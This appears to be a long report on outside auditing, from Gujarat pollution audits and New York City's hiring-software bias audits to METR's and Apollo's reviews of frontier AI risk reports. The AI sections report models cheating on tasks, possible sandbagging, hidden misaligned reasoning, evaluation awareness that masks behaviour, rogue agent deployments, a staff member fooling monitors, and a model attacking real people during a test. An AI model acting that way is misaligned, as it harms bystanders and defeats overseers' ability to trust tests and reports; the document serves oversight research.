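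The case for random back-checks still holds, because a back-check tests the auditor, who could be careful only at the factories likely to be checked if the pattern were predictable. An inspector trying to find the worst factory should use everything the board already knows. The board's information was still poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A letter reminding factories of their obligations had no significant effect, according to the study's *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018).

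### Whether it would work for AI evaluators

Gujarat had advantages that AI overseers lack. It had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join than the experiment needed. The engineering colleges could check those firms without competing with them for the same factories. Above all, the auditors were measuring something physical, so two competent laboratories that measure particulates in the same chimney should get similar answers.

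The accuracy bonus is the hardest part of the Gujarat design to transfer to AI evaluation. Two competent teams that test whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack may get very different answers because one had more time or a better idea. If the second team finds less than the first, nobody knows whether the first exaggerated or the second missed something. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a back-check could therefore penalise a team for discovering a danger that the checkers overlooked.

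Repeating an AI evaluation may also cost as much as the original, but repeating only a fifth of the tests would add about 20% to the bill. Gujarat's back-checkers took the same measurements as the auditors, so a repeated reading was presumably not much cheaper than the first. The board could have afforded the back-checks because they covered only a fifth of the readings.

A bigger difficulty is that back-checks deter less when an evaluator does few evaluations. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 factories a year. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of being back-checked, the team would have about a 96% chance of at least one back-check that year. An AI evaluator that assessed two models a year would have a 36% chance, and might reasonably gamble on not being checked. An overseer could reduce this problem by repeating some tests from every evaluation instead of all the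 tests from a few.

An overseer can also use a back-check to detect fabrication without determining how dangerous a model is. The overseer could ask for the records of an evaluator's tests, confirm that the tests took place, and have someone else rescore a sample of the model's answers. Checks like these would have caught much of what went wrong in Gujarat, but like any replication, they would miss a badly chosen test.

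Random assignment works only if several evaluators are competent to answer the same question. If only one team can judge a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, drawing lots achieves nothing. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex fields might last longer than one year. But even with just three suitable teams, random assignment would prevent a developer from replacing a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one, as prosecutors say Vale did before Brumadinho.

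A small field might depend more on reputation. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that some Gujarat auditors did good work even under the old system and seemed to earn more for it, though the estimates were imprecise. Their clients also received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that good auditors stayed in business by using their reputations to protect selected factories from the board. This is not quite what a regulator wants from an honest auditor, and most of the market still did poor work.

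Separating the developer's money from the evaluator's findings seems the easiest part to apply to AI, because it requires no agreement on how to measure danger. There are already proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool. *Outsider Oversight* warns that when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may in practice be no different from the company auditing itself. A pool would change only the payment, whereas the board in Gujarat could also make a factory admit its assigned auditor, and had cut off the utilities of about one in ten factories in the year before the experiment.

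## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an outside "bias audit" of any software that plays a large part in choosing which job applicants, or which employees up for promotion, go forward. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law took effect before the audit duties that some governments have since placed on frontier developers, and it has been in force long enough to have a record. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

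### Who must commission an audit, and who may do one

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool. The vendor may arrange an audit for its customers, but the employer remains responsible for having one that is less than a year old.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's 2023 rules define narrowly. An employer needs an audit if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a software score equally with an interview, and never uses the score to overrule the interviewer, does not need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered.

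The rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on every issue within the audit's scope, which is close to the PCAOB's description of an objective specialist. They exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor.

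The rules set no competence requirements for auditors, who need no degree, licence or experience. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers from the agency that enforces the law, confirms that there is no list of approved auditors. Even Gujarat's old system required degrees and recertification. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) includes comments on the draft rules from a member of the public, who warned that companies would have to rely on an unregulated auditing market.

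Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and the resulting ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Employers aren't fined for a bad result, because the law doesn't require them to act on one.

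### The impact ratio

The central measure is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 100 of the men and 42 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

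US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, but employers know that a ratio below 0.8 looks bad. In the example, three fewer women would have lowered the ratio to 0.78.

A single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. The city's rules include a sample audit of 2,571 applicants in which only one ratio falls below 0.8. It is 0.789, for Native American women, and it is based on 17 applicants, of whom the tool selected seven. If the tool had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave any group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the ratios, as long as the summary explains why and gives the group's numbers.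 An auditor could therefore lawfully omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the city's own example. The exemption has a good statistical basis, but Wright and colleagues found that published audits had used it to omit 20% of their ratios, mostly those of indigenous groups.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not show whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.0 for every large group.

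The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, although it is also illegal for employers to discriminate on those grounds. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled what Wright and colleagues call the first case of algorithmic hiring bias, over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York bias audit of that system could have found no bias at all, because it would not have checked for age discrimination.

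Many applicants decline to state their sex or race, and auditors are not allowed to guess. Suppose that in the example another 100 people left the question blank, and that the software selected 35 of the 50 men among them and 15 of the 50 women. The true selection rates are then 54% and 38%, and the ratio is 0.70, but the published ratio is still 0.84. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audited tools could have ratios below 0.8 after accounting for such missing data.

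For tools that give scores, comparing how many men and women score above the median can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two rates is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, they could all be men.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, they found 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample included disproportionately many companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers, such as those hiring warehouse staff.

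These numbers can't establish widespread violations of the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers posted were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

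An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit. The fines for not posting are at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a discrimination case for much more. New York's employers can show only the audits they like, as Vale could with opinions on its dam. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove employers are doing this.

More audits appeared later, but by early November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found only 116. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers and auditors also overwrote old audits when they posted new ones.

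### One problem or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It had received none by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Complaints were unlikely to work well anyway, because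 rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

The department had also looked at the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

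This was in effect a back-check of the regulator, and the regulator did badly. The 17 are only potential violations, and the department has not accepted them all. But the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so they were probably among the more conscientious. Neither count includes companies that failed to publish a required audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is literally true, since a missing audit doesn't prove non-compliance, but it would be more convincing if the department had looked for violations. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to look for them. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

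According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, conduct more thorough reviews and use the technology office regularly. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found. The refusals matter more than the promises because they leave employers that publish nothing as safe from enforcement as before.

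The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, describes a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of tough enforcement. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But the rules for bias audits seem unchanged, since the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed no amendment as of August 2026.

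### The case for a narrow measure

The city requires a calculation consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection, which has considerable advantages over asking auditors for a general opinion on whether a tool is fair. Two auditors with the same records will get the same ratio, so a lenient auditor has little room to skew it, and an inspector who knows nothing about machine learning can check it with a calculator. The lack of any rule on auditors' qualifications matters less because the required calculation is simple division. An open-ended audit would let an employer look for a favorable method as well as a friendly auditor.

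A common measure also makes audits comparable. Gerchick and colleagues could combine all 116 audits into one dataset, which they could not have done with written discussions of fairness. Most hiring decisions by people receive no audit, so even a crude number about software gives applicants more information than they have about the recruiter who reads their CV.

The weakness here is that the city standardised the formula but not the data, so auditors can still affect the result through the data they use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may use only certain years or regions if the summary discloses this. Where an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data instead, but the city has set no standard for how to produce such data or how few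 records are too few.

A narrow measure still seems better for a regulator with few specialists, provided that the rules also specify the data and people don't mistake the measure for a broader one. New York also did poorly on the second condition. The law calls the exercise a "bias audit," and some news reports in 2023 said companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias.

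Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that borrows from New York City's but requires employers to disclose their use of hiring software rather than have it audited, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law takes effect in October 2027.

### Who could rely on a published audit

The city could not justifiably treat a posted audit as evidence that a tool was fair, or even that the audit met the rules, given what the Comptroller's staff found. It could rely on the ratios after modest checking. This would be far easier than checking most AI evaluations, because the department could ask for the records behind a sample of audits and recalculate the ratios. The department would also need to ask employers that posted no audit how they use their software, because checking published audits cannot reveal this.

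Applicants can learn even less from an audit. Its ratios describe how groups fared in the past, often at several companies at once, and don't show how the tool will treat a particular CV. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who distrusts the software may request another form of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

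An employer that buys a tool often receives an audit from the vendor, based on records from many customers. The rules allow the employer to use this audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. But the combined records can hide a disparity at one company. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women there, so that the women's selection rate is 0.60 of the men's, while at the vendor's other customers it selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The combined ratio is correctly calculated as 0.96, but the company would still be answerable under discrimination law for its own results. It could find the disparity in an afternoon by calculating the ratio from its own records.

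## METR's reviews of AI companies' own risk reports

New York's auditors calculate the impact ratios themselves, whereas frontier AI developers have begun to write their own safety arguments and ask an outsider to test them. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has done several such reviews since August 2025. Its role resembles that of an auditor examining the work of a company's specialist. The developer's staff supply the data, choose the assumptions and reach a conclusion, and METR judges whether that conclusion is justified. But an auditor can withhold a clean opinion if the company refuses to hand over records, while METR sees what the developer agrees to show it. In most of these reviews, the developer also had a say over what METR could publish.

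### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to OpenAI's published account of the model's safety tests, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to sabotage their work or deceive them about its abilities, or to survive on its own outside human control. METR expected the same of a somewhat better model.

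METR gathered part of the evidence itself. It found that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two and a quarter hours. This result fit the trend from earlier models. METR also used another AI model to search 789 test runs for signs of "sandbagging" (doing badly on purpose) and found no clear evidence.

The absence of dishonest plans in a model's written reasoning is reassuring only if the model wasn't trained to leave them out. If OpenAI had penalised GPT-5 for writing down such plans, the model might have learned to carry them out without writing them down. An evaluator can't rule this out by reading transcripts, so METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind METR's conclusions and asked the company to confirm them.

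| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told it, in summary | What would follow if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave GPT-5 no reason to hide relevant information | No direct training pressure to disguise misaligned reasoning, and no artificially suppressed abilities | Clean reasoning would mean little, and test scores could be too low |
| GPT-5's capacity for sandbagging and sabotage was not a large jump | Its abilities matched the growth in training compute, and its reasoning was no harder to monitor than METR supposed | Experience with earlier models would be a poor guide |
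| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known contrary evidence, and no internal tools that drastically improved performance | METR would have tested a weaker system than OpenAI's staff had |

The estimate of GPT-5's software skill depended least on these answers, but the conclusion about deception depended on them heavily because METR had no other way to learn how OpenAI had trained the model.

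METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers had raised its confidence in the results. The answers deserve some weight, since a company that lies to an evaluator in writing takes a risk. But when METR used a similar checklist in November 2025 for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it warned that it had not verified the answers and had assumed they were true. Readers also can't examine the full answers on GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, said in an online discussion that METR had left out the checklist's specific language and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that no omission affected the conclusions.

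OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in June 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat either report as formal oversight.

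METR (2026) had less evidence of its own for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often on the software tasks that METR could not say how long a task the model could handle. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR trusted none of these figures, and it relied partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

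### An answer that Anthropic had to correct

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting hidden weaknesses in code. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, poor at hiding its actions and unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

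METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes two months of exchanges with Anthropic. The company gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its tests for misaligned behaviour, and internal evidence on how autonomously Opus 4 could work. It also completed an assurance checklist. METR then asked for details on the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, a "deceptive" persona in early versions of the model, the growth in computing power between models, training pressure on the written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report.

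The question about training pressure turned out to matter most. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff looked again and found that it may not have been, and the company revised parts of its report. Anthropic appears to have given the wrong assurance in good faith, and the error came to light because METR asked a follow-up question instead of accepting the first answer.

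METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak test because, if a quarter of the relevant employees knew of a discrepancy, a single random interview would miss it 75% of the time, while ten would miss it about 6%.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which were small and marked in place. METR found them justified on balance, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted material about differences between models, because it had affected METR's verdict. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power, but did not publish the estimate. METR could not directly verify it.

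METR agreed that the risk was very low but listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six significant and seventeen minor ones in an earlier draft. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might have learned to hide misaligned aims without reasoning about them in writing. The corrected answer made this more plausible, but METR still thought it unlikely, and not enough to create a serious risk in a model with such limited abilities.

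### Opus 4.6 and the value of the first draft

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same kind of argument for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR another internal critique and the full report, including five passages it planned to redact, and responded to more than two dozen questions. METR thought that publishing the five passages would do little for public understanding, but that some information from one of them could be released with little downside. It also corrected the reasons Anthropic gave for two redactions. Anthropic had labeled one passage intellectual property when it contained only other commercially sensitive information, and had cited "public safety" for another that also concerned operational security.

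The private answers settled some of METR's objections and strengthened others. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that the older model's good behaviour was reassuring. After seeing confidential details of the training, METR thought the models might differ too much for this argument to hold. Anthropic also told METR that one experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that the other results contained undiscovered errors.

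METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, partly because the model might recognise them as tests. While measuring the models' abilities, METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not used identical methods to detect cheating in the two models. METR based its confidence in the overall verdict partly on the weeks Opus 4.6 had already been in public use without a major incident.

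Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR published reviews of both versions. The revisions resolved two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original. This is good advice for overseers, who need to know how well the developer argues without outside help because the next risk report may not get a review.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could veto publication, but it did not. METR made only one redaction, rewording a minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between the two models.

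### A sound conclusion on inadequate evidence

In May 2026 METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that a model could automate scientific research. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, so it could not automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low in all of them. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

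METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what Anthropic supplied: an internal review, some results from monitoring the pace of research, the survey questions, and summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff. METR also obtained examples of the model's mistakes through further correspondence. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions, and METR did not judge whether the company should have published more of this evidence.

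The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Of the 16 participants, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and it had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that, after follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

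The survey had worse problems than one miscounted answer. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely" and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result, so even unanimous answers could not establish that the risk was very low.

Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied high risk, and not with the other eleven, so the conversations could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It also noted that the survey's heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". It doubted that staff could judge such things at all, since experienced programmers in METR's 2025 experiment took 19% longer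 when they could use AI tools but believed that the tools made them faster.

METR also found gaps in Anthropic's argument that were unrelated to the survey. Progress might speed up dangerously without full automation if AI agents ran experiments and wrote all the code while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also not explained why AI research would be automated before, say, dangerous work in biology.

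METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original risk report.

An auditor in this position would accept the company's figure because of other evidence and would not use the specialist's report. An overseer should likewise separate METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 from its verdict on Anthropic's method. Months of uneventful public use are decent evidence about a model already on the market, but nobody had that evidence when Anthropic decided to release it. METR's agreement is therefore better support for keeping Opus 4.6 available than for the original release decision, and it does not support using a similar survey for the next model.

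METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so it published a second version of the review that anticipated the change. In that version the missing answer appears only in a footnote and an appendix. Anthropic again had the right to veto both.

### Four companies and a silent exit

For the pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own case about risk instead of reviewing a developer's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also told METR privately how they used and monitored AI agents in their own work. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

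METR wanted to know whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find it or shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR gathered some of the evidence first-hand. The METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's notes, which are comparable to the written reasoning that current models need for their hardest thinking. On other points METR relied on the companies' statements, including that they had not intentionally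 trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was better than letting them veto it. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

However, the companies could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before approving the release of their information. If a company had left because it disliked its confidential report, METR's public conclusions would have covered only the companies with less to hide. There is no evidence that any company left, but readers would not have known if one had. Gujarat's regulator had a similar gap in its information about factories that never submitted an audit.

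The companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective.

METR depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and it says this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

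Leaving out a poorly supported claim is ordinary caution, but METR does not mention also leaving out flattering claims that are poorly supported. The lack of comparisons is another drawback, because a regulator with few inspectors would like to know which of the four companies to visit first.

### Competence, objectivity and scope

METR seems well qualified to judge how capable AI agents are at software work and how well developers monitor them. It says it lacks the relevant expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so it did not look deeply into whether AI research is a good early indicator for those areas. An overseer worried about them needs another evaluator.

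METR's record on objectivity is mixed. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have given it access to models and free use of them. A developer could withdraw both. One reader of the Frontier Risk Report's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is probably true as long as evaluation is voluntary.

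An evaluator can avoid this dependence by working apart from the company, but then it learns less. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers, with little help from Google DeepMind, spent about a day a week for three months on a safety argument the company had published. They found a serious weakness in its assumption that an AI model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. As a counterexample, they pointed to a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without any stealth. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument in deciding to release its model, and they had no way to discover an error like the one METR found in Anthropic's account of its training.

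Scope is the weakest of the three for METR. It could not confirm for itself how developers had trained their models, how much computing power they had used, or whether they had reported every relevant incident. Ernst & Young's audits of Sino-Forest also failed on scope, because they relied on data that came only from the company. METR handled this weakness better because it asked how Anthropic knew what it claimed and told readers what it had taken on trust.

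### Relying on a review that a dishonest developer could beat

When it published its October 2025 review, METR said it had to assume good faith behind many of Anthropic's answers and that its own practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. METR still stands by its conclusions. No company's publication review changed them, and METR states that the Frontier Risk Report's redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR also had evidence that no developer controlled, such as its own tests and the public record of released models. For GPT-5, METR thought that faking the results undetected would have required an unlikely leap in ability.

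In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also argues that OpenAI detected the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour and told METR about it, which suggests that OpenAI would notice and report something worse. This inference is reasonable for clumsy misbehaviour, but METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may only have become better at avoiding detection.

These are good reasons to trust METR's honesty, and fairly good reasons to accept its verdicts on models that could not yet do much harm. But they don't protect an overseer against false information from a developer. That matters more as models improve, because METR's verdicts then depend less on the models' limited abilities and more on what the developer says about training and monitoring.

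An overseer can put more weight on METR's criticisms than on its agreement. Anthropic could have blocked the May 2026 review and had an obvious reason to dislike it, so the weaknesses it reports are unlikely to be exaggerated. A favourable review is weaker evidence when the company can block publication, because an unfavourable one might never have appeared. Anthropic reduced this problem in 2026 by letting METR announce that each review was under way, so readers would have noticed if one was never published. Readers had no such warning of the silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report.

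An overseer also has to check which model a verdict covers. METR's May 2026 review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models and explicitly excluded the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic had by August raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters that it had previously missed, another case in which a developer's honest account of itself would have been wrong.

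Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its mission, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so as of that report. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if he were the Trust, he would at least ask for one next time. Such a request would let an overseer, rather than the company's management, decide when a review happens. The reviewer would still need a way to check the developer's answers. METR wrote in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

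## Tests that the AI model recognises as tests

METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would have exposed hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model might have recognised them as tests. Apollo Research, the evaluator that focuses on scheming, had run into the same problem before the model's release and declined to give an opinion.

### Apollo's thirteen days with Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Opus 4.6, includes a short statement co-written with Apollo. Apollo received early versions of the model on January 24 and 26. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, which would take a long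 time to develop. It gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to count its work as evidence for or against the model.

The statement doesn't give the length of Apollo's access, but Anthropic had released the model by February 6, at most thirteen days after Apollo first saw it.

In auditing terms, this was a disclaimer of opinion. Auditors usually issue one because records are missing, but Apollo had its transcripts and doubted that they could support a conclusion. Running the same tests for another month would have produced more transcripts with the same defect.

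Apollo demonstrated in 2024 that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings, as it recounts in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). An overseer who checked Apollo's track record would have found a good one, but could not have told from it whether Apollo's tests still worked on a new model.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic buried Apollo's result as a procedural footnote. That is a little unfair, since the statement has its own heading in the system card, but the critic is right that losing a leading evaluator's opinion is serious. A bigger risk is that someone will quote only half of the statement, because "Apollo found no egregious misalignment" is true but sounds like a pass on its own.

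### Why a pass counts for less

A test is useful to an overseer if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a probability *p* that a model would do serious harm in real use. The test catches a share *d* of harmful models that don't recognise it. Harmful models recognise it with probability *a*, and in the worst case they always behave well when they do. If safe models always pass, then:

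Chance that a harmful model passes: *m* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

Chance that a model that passed is harmful = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and *d* at 90%, a pass lowers the chance of harm to about 1% if no model recognises the test. If harmful models recognise it 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%, which makes it little more useful than a pollution certificate in Gujarat.

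Real models may be less extreme than this, but awareness of a test can change their behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's chief executive (Hobbhahn, 2025), reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model recognises the test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm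 real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised they were being tested. Good behaviour in the test fits both explanations, so it can't settle the disagreement.

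### From 2.3% to 96%

AISI had also tested an early version of Opus 4.6, over three working days. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. Unlike Apollo, it reported this as a finding, but warned that the model might behave differently outside the test. It also used several methods to measure the model's awareness of being tested, and Anthropic's system card gives the results.

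| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions in which the model mentioned a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correctly picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single interaction as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

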